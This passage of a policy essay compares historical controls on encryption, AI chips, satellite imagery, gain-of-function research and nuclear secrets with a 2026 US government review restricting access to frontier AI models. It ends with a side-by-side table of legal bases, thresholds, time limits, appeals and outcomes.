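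Exporters of more sensitive products must submit a classification request and, for many destinations, wait 30 days. These products include certain high-capacity network equipment, source code that is not public, and quantum cryptography. One category, for example, covers network equipment that uses keys longer than 80 bits and carries at least 250 megabits of encrypted data a second. An office at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the requests.

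If BIS hasn't objected after 30 days, the company may export. BIS can pause this period while it gets more information, or for any other reason it considers necessary for an accurate classification. It can also ask further questions after the 30 days and suspend the permission if the company doesn't answer. The company has much more certainty than Anthropic had in June 2026, but it isn't guaranteed an answer within a month.

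### Code as speech

Two professors challenged the controls as restrictions on free speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other researchers. In August 1997 a federal judge in California ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. The judge also issued an injunction but suspended it two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

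Bernstein won again on 6 May 1999. Writing for the majority of a three-judge panel in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) found that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. But the ruling never took effect. The government asked for a rehearing in June, and on 30 September a majority of the appeals court's active judges agreed to one. The order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), also withdrew the panel's opinion.

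The government changed the regulations before the rehearing could produce a replacement opinion. People still cite the panel's opinion for its reasoning, but it is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it. Mark and Scher incorrectly say the reason is that the government withdrew the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence to export an electronic version. A trial judge ruled that source code was too functional to be protected speech. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for the region disagreed. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

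This was only a partial victory, because Martin wrote that national security could still justify regulating the code for what it does, provided the government showed that the harm was real and that the regulation would directly reduce it. He sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Unlike the opinion in Bernstein's case, Martin's remains a precedent, though only in four states.

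### Why the controls loosened

The timing suggests that Bernstein's lawsuit helped. The government announced its new policy four months after losing before the panel, while its request for a rehearing was pending. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel had held that the controls on source code could not be separated from those on other encryption products, so a final defeat could have ended both. The 2000 rule also gave people who published free source code most of what Bernstein and Junger wanted.

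But officials had begun loosening the controls long before either professor sued, and no court forced them to lift the controls on commercial products in 2000. The lawsuits explain the treatment of source code better than they explain why companies could now sell browsers with strong encryption abroad.

Companies argued that foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But Commerce and the NSA found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from foreign manufacturers. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign security products and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a single-character key. The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, mainly because American companies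 dominated the software market, although the controls could not stop major powers from making their own encryption.

It also warned that strict controls would encourage foreign companies to fill the gap. By 2000 Commerce was worried about this and promised to protect American exporters from any disadvantage if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members. The October rule eased exports to those countries. This is good evidence that foreign competition affected the later steps, even though Clinton had told officials they could ignore foreign availability.

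Industry constantly pressed for looser controls, but the figures it relied on were poor. One survey put known losses from the controls at $160 million in 1993. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated the same year that $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Even individual lost sales were hard to attribute to the controls, because a foreign customer might have chosen another supplier for its price.

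The growth of online commerce probably did the most to end the strict controls. While banks were the main customers for strong encryption, the government could exempt them. Once shops, hospitals and ordinary companies needed it too, the exemptions had to cover more and more customers. The 2000 rule combined earlier exemptions for banks, health care and online merchants into one for all private customers. Online commerce also strengthened the other causes, since it gave companies more sales to lose and foreign companies more reason to compete.

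The National Research Council considered widespread encryption inevitable in the long run, but thought that keeping some controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt. By that standard the controls achieved something, but they also left Americans with weaker security.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it doesn't help the criminal break into a hospital's computers. A model that is good at hacking might, so the argument for restricting it is stronger. That argument is weaker when the restrictions keep the model from defenders, who lose protection much as the buyers of browsers with weak encryption did.

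Encryption was very difficult to control because it was easy to copy. A single disk taken abroad could be copied perfectly any number of times, and a mathematician could memorize the method and take it across a border. Published model weights are hard to control for the same reason, but a hosted model stays under its provider's control. The methods that undermined the encryption controls, such as printing the code or posting it online, would not give anyone access to Fable 5 unless its weights leaked.

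Central control of a hosted model also makes mistakes easier to undo. Anthropic loosened Fable's filters for its customers within about two months of tightening them, whereas nobody could recall the export-grade encryption installed on servers around the world. A bad restriction on a hosted model can still do harm, but it is less likely to cause a security flaw 15 years later.

An encryption company usually can't see what its customers write, which is why the Clinton administration wanted key recovery. Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already receive their users' requests, so they can watch for misuse and block suspicious accounts. The government therefore has less need to exclude whole nationalities, though a skilled spy might still look like an ordinary customer.

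De Mooy wants the government to publish a "bit-length equivalent for AI" by naming the abilities that trigger a review, such as automated hacking. Hacking ability is much harder to measure than key length, because no single number describes how well a model can hack. An engineer in 1996 knew whether a product had a 40-bit or a 56-bit key. The encryption controls were also less orderly than De Mooy's example makes them sound, since officials in the early 1990s published a limit for weak products and used their discretion for most stronger ones.

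The speech cases offer AI developers only limited help. Martin protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's weights for that purpose, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights secret, so they can hardly claim that a limit on hosted access stops them from publishing. A developer that wanted to post its weights and code online would have a case more like Bernstein's.

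The current encryption rule may be more useful to AI policy than the court cases, because it already covers some hacking tools. If software uses encryption and can attack or disrupt networks, its maker must file a classification request. The maker can then sell immediately to customers in countries on a published list, most of them allies, and after 30 days to private customers in most other countries. Sales to governments outside the list need a licence. A similar rule for AI models would have let Anthropic keep serving customers in Norway while officials examined the risk from Russia.

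## Chips, satellites, pathogens and nuclear knowledge

The encryption controls always rested on a statute, so they are a poor guide to how long controls can last without one. Research on dangerous viruses is a better guide, because since 2014 presidents have restricted it mostly by deciding what the government will fund. The AI chip controls are the closest legal parallel to the June 12 directive, because they now rest on the same act and also began with a letter to one company. Private satellites and nuclear knowledge have their own licensing statutes, but in 2026 officials limited satellite images by asking the companies.

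### A chip letter that became a rule

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for any future export to China, Hong Kong or Russia of its A100 and H100 chips, which companies use to train AI models. The requirement took effect immediately, according to Nvidia's filing with the stock market regulator, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The government imposed it through an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received four years later. Nvidia's letter cited the risk of military use in general, while Anthropic's cited military intelligence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) noted that BIS rarely used such letters at the time.

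Nvidia risked losing about $400 million of sales. Within days, the government authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and let it keep using its Hong Kong business for logistics until September 2023, according to PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs* (2022). Anthropic waited two weeks for a comparable concession for its foreign staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed the letter only six weeks later, on 7 October 2022, with a rule on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It revised the rule a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and a companion rule. BIS didn't wait for public comment before the first rule took effect, but it gave every chip maker the same numerical thresholds. Commerce never issued a rule of this kind after the June 12 directive.

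### Designing below the threshold

Chip makers used the published thresholds to design chips that the 2022 rule didn't cover. The rule applied to a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

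In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. The processing score is now the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), so both it and the A800 needed a licence. BIS also began dividing the score by the chip's area to catch companies that spread the same processing power over several smaller chips.

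Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion such operations a second, for a score of 2,368. For a chip as densely packed as the H20, the controls started at 2,400. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to fall below that limit, which it does by 1.3%.

The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training models, so the threshold partly worked. But the H20 was good at running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and BIS had not included memory speed in the score. A published test of AI models would have the same weakness if it measured one dangerous ability and missed another. The executive order's secret test could also miss dangerous abilities, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

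### The H20 and payment for licences

The government closed the gap in 2025 with another letter. On 9 April it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the restriction was overdue because Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, probably in breach of existing rules on supercomputers.

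Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with a published rule, but it still abruptly lost its market for the chip. A published threshold gives companies less certainty when officials can also restrict sales by letter.

This letter didn't become a general rule with a new threshold. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would follow, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under these licences. Lawyers immediately questioned whether this was legal, since ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies with the best standing to sue had little reason to, because the licences restored their sales. Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, although it gave the government promises about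 security instead of money.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, whose score is about 15,800, if the US government got a 25% cut. BIS published the change in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions and setting conditions, such as proof that American customers had enough chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the chips have to pass through American territory so that the government can legally collect its share.

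Chip licences follow a set procedure. The State, Energy and Defense departments get 30 days to comment on an application, and if they disagree, the president decides, according to Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). An exporter that is refused can appeal to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the appeal is a weak safeguard if the head has a strong view of the outcome. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the current head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

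### Chips in late 2026

BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. The figures come from licence data that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under ECRA to publish (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Mast called it the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. Nearly a third of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

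Mast could do this because the exporters had applied for licences. The requests to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 produced no applications for a committee chair to publish.

Few of the approved chips reached China. By May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any, partly because the Chinese government had advised them against buying it. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under China's case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

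Four years of American restrictions gave China a reason to build its own chips, and once it had started, loosening the restrictions didn't bring Chinese customers back. It is hard to say how much of this the restrictions caused, since China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

Chinese companies also rented chips they couldn't buy. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, and new data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing power (roughly 760 H200s). It also requires licences for chips going to several countries, including the four above and the United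 Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The November rule is mostly an example of how to put a licensing requirement in writing. It has a number, a list of destinations and a 60-day comment period. But BIS kept the power to add requirements by informing a company, according to National Law Review. BIS also maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised many of the companies involved. Only weeks earlier, Nvidia had told data centres to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

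Differences between chips and AI models make chip controls look more effective than controls on model access would be. A rival needs years to build a factory for advanced chips, so a restriction can protect a lead for years, whereas a model's lead may last only months. Officials can also calculate a chip's score from its data sheet, but they can't calculate a model's hacking ability that way. A hosted model is easier to control in one respect, because its developer can cut off access, while Nvidia can't easily take back a chip it has delivered.

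### Licences for satellites

An American company needs a Commerce Department licence to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, the department has 120 days to decide on an application or tell the applicant what is holding it up. A company refused a licence can get a hearing and then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which ECRA prevents most exporters from doing.

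The government can also order licensed companies to limit what they photograph or sell during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. The Commerce Secretary gives the order at the request of the Defence Secretary or the Secretary of State. No administration is publicly known to have used this power formally. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of the country, for about $1.9 million a month. The payments compensated the seller for lost sales and gave the government a reason to end the deal when it no longer needed the images.

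The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress included in the defence act for 1997, bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel and the Palestinian territories that are more detailed than those available from foreign sellers. *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*, by the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, contrasts this limit with much of the rest of the region, where images typically showed objects half a metre across.

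Tying a limit to foreign availability does little unless someone is required to check what is available. The amendment's limit should have loosened as foreign satellites improved, but officials kept it at two metres for more than 20 years. They lowered it to 0.4 metres only in 2020, about eight years after a French satellite began producing half-metre images.

A broader rule that took effect in July 2020 deals with this by putting each satellite system in a tier:

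- If foreign companies offer substantially the same images, the system gets few conditions and is exempt from shutter control.
- If only other American companies offer them, the government can use shutter control.
- If nobody else offers them, the government can also add temporary conditions, which expire after at most three years.

In August 2023, as the first three years ended, Commerce removed 39 of the temporary conditions. The Israeli case suggests that officials would probably have moved more slowly if they had had to act on their own initiative.

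A similar rule for AI would lift a restriction on a model once an equivalent was available that the restriction didn't cover. By the recent estimates for hacking, this would happen about seven months after the model's launch. Someone would have to test foreign models regularly, and the American and British testing centres already do some of this.

### The requests to satellite companies in 2026

The statute did not keep the government from using informal pressure. Days after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, delayed new images of the Gulf by four days, then extended the delay to two weeks and a larger area. Its competitor Vantor restricted who could buy images of parts of the region. Both companies have federal contracts, and both said no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite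 companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government.

In early April Planet went further and indefinitely withheld images of Iran and the surrounding region taken since 9 March. This time it told customers that the US government had requested it. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, stresses that this was a request, not an order. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, interviewed for *'It probably will start a precedent'*, thought it was the first time that images of such a large region had become unavailable.

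Planet had good reason to agree. The US government is the satellite companies' largest customer, according to a New York Times essay by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). For officials, a request also avoids the legal limits on a shutter control order. The Commerce Secretary would have to issue such an order under the terms of a licence, and officials could not issue one for a system whose images foreign companies already match.

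Customers can do little about this because satellite companies have no general duty to publish their images promptly, as Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out. Journalists lost much useful evidence. They had used satellite images to investigate the missile that hit a girls' school in Minab, and found that it was probably American, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts that on 2 March, before the Pentagon gave details, CNN published an image of the operations centre in Kuwait where six American service members died.

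Iran probably lost less. Kevin O'Connell, former head of the government's Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. The 2020 rule was supposed to prevent American companies from having to hold back images that an enemy can buy elsewhere.

The restrictions have loosened slowly. In July Planet restored images of nearly 800 sites in Iran, but images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza stayed restricted, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). By November it had restored only part of its coverage of the region. The practice had also spread to Europe. The EU confirmed on 5 November that it restricts some images from its own satellites, and it had earlier delayed images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

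The request to Planet lasted far longer than the GPT-5.6 preview, even though satellite companies are covered by the kind of statute that critics want for AI. So a law with criteria and appeals will not stop officials from asking for more than it allows. It would at least give a developer a legal reason to refuse, if the developer could do without the government's goodwill.

Satellite images are easier to restrict effectively than AI models because a picture of a ship or an aircraft loses most of its value to an attacker within days. A two-week delay may therefore achieve most of what the government wants. A model that can find software flaws will be about as useful to an attacker after two weeks, unless defenders have used the time to repair those flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend much less on government sales than satellite companies do.

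### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism a new ability, often to find out whether nature could do the same. In 2011, two laboratories changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work helped the world prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that an accident might start one. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents with anthrax and flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom.

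On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. It had no special statute for this and didn't need one, because the government can usually decide which research to fund.

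The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. An agency head could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security. Some MERS researchers, for example, needed to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. As with the 2022 chip letter, officials first imposed a broad restriction and then narrowed it through exceptions.

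NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. Its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, then began reviewing risky proposals individually before funding them. The reviewers were officials, and the department did not publish their names or the reasons for their decisions. They reviewed three projects in the first five years, mainly because agencies only had to send them experiments that were "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen. GAO found in 2023 that the department had not explained what this phrase meant.

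The department approved flu projects from both of the original ferret laboratories under the new system, so the pause mostly delayed their work. It may have had more effect on younger scientists who chose safer topics, but that is hard to measure because it would require counting grant applications that were never written.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, covering more organisms and requiring universities to assess their own projects first. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Institutions that broke the new terms could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH then identified more than 40 projects that might be covered and asked scientists to suspend work on them. The 120 days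 ended in early September 2025 without a replacement.

Three presidents kept some restriction on this research between 2014 and 2025 without a statute for it. Each replaced the previous administration's policy but kept the power to restrict the research. This is the best evidence that executive control over access to AI models could also last, even if no single order does.

Several conditions that AI reviews lack helped it last. Universities depend on federal grants, whereas the leading AI developers raise their own money. Virologists have no industry behind them that loses billions of dollars during a pause. After Covid-19, politicians who believed the pandemic had started in a laboratory wanted tighter restrictions.

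Tying oversight to federal funding also left a large gap. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and the university said it had not needed federal clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself. Controls on AI that were enforced only through government funding would miss most frontier development.

The pause also came at an earlier stage than the AI review does. Officials stopped virologists before they did the experiment, but the executive order concerns models that developers have already built or nearly finished. By then the dangerous ability exists, leaving only the question of who may use it.

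### Secrets from birth

American law restricts knowledge about nuclear weapons more strictly than any other kind. Under the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. People often call such information "born secret", and the rule applies no matter who discovered it. A physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home, without ever seeing a government document, could be breaking the law by publishing it.

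Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. In 1940 a group led by the physicist Leo Szilard withheld results showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it, according to a history quoted by Mark and Scher. Keeping one measurement secret may have delayed the German programme by years, though the programme also had too little money and too few people.

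The act has a separate rule for civilian technology. An American who wants to help another country produce nuclear material needs authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, who must first get the State Department's agreement and consult other agencies. Regulations give general permission for many kinds of help to listed countries. Anything else needs individual authorisation, which can take many months. A reactor engineer can therefore advise a British company far more easily than a Chinese one.

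Like the export controls on Americans who support foreign military intelligence, this rule covers what people do, including advice and training, so officials don't have to show that an item left the country. A statute on AI models could take the same approach by requiring authorisation to provide a service to certain countries while permitting the same service to allies.

Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act could also be a precedent for classifying AI research. They point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have any, but they say secrecy may have contributed to this indirectly. Its contribution was probably modest, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large factories to make, so knowing the design isn't enough to build one. Someone with a model's weights needs only computers, which they can rent.

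The act also took effect when the government owned nearly everything in the nuclear field. AI research is spread across companies and universities in many countries, and much of it is already published, so a rule making new discoveries secret from the start would cover only part of it.

### The *Progressive* case

The main test of the secrecy rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article about it and sent a draft to the Department of Energy. The department said the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. When the editors refused, the department went to court.

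Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a country build the bomb sooner. He preferred to risk wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom to publish than to risk nuclear war by wrongly allowing the article.

The injunction stopped the magazine from publishing, but other people set out to reconstruct the information, partly to show that it wasn't secret. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeals court had heard arguments a few days before the government dropped the case but never ruled, so nobody knows whether the secrecy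 rule is constitutional when the government applies it to a private person's own work.

Legion's suit over the June 12 directive also ended before a ruling, but the government dropped the 1979 case because it had no secret left to protect. The 1979 case is most relevant to open-weight models and published research, where one independent copy can make a restriction pointless. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is a rival launching an equally good one.

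Judges may also find Warren's reasoning harder to apply to AI. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to require proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government could describe what a hydrogen bomb would do, but it never publicly explained the particular danger of Fable 5.

### The six gates side by side

The table also covers encryption and the 2026 AI gate. For chips and satellite images, it lists the published rules and the letters or requests that officials used alongside them, because companies had to deal with both.

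| | Encryption | Chips | Satellite images | Pathogen research | Nuclear knowledge | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Arms and export control statutes | ECRA | 1992 licensing act; requests in 2026 | Power over federal grants | Atomic Energy Act | ECRA for the directive; executive order for the review |
| **Who decides** | State Department, then Commerce, with the NSA | Commerce and other agencies, then the president | Commerce, with Defense and State | Funding agencies and the health department | Energy Department, with State for transfers abroad | Commerce for the directive; NSA on which models the review covers |
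| **Published threshold** | Key length, for some products | Processing score, since October 2022 | What foreign companies offer, since 2020 | A description of risky experiments, with no number | Categories of information | None |
| **Time limit** | None at first; 30 days for many products from 2000 | 30 days for agencies to comment; none for letters | 120 days for licences; three years for temporary conditions; none for requests | None for the 2014 pause | None | Up to 30 days for the review; none for the directive |
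| **Appeal** | No independent appeal at first; classification appeals by 2000 | Inside Commerce, with very little court review | Hearing, then court; none for requests | No independent appeal | The government must persuade a judge to stop publication | None |
| **Change in behaviour** | Companies sold weaker products to everyone | Nvidia redesigned chips; Chinese companies rented them abroad | Planet withheld images; foreign sellers filled gaps | Projects stopped or waited; privately funded work continued | Scientists and companies kept designs secret | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6; Anthropic limited Mythos to US organisations |
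| **How long it lasted** | Strict limits until 2000; some rules remain | Since August 2022, with many changes | Licensing continues; the April 2026 request was only partly relaxed by November | Pause of 38 months, then new policies in 2017, 2024 and 2025 | Since 1946; the *Progressive* injunction lasted about six months | Directive 18 days; review continues |
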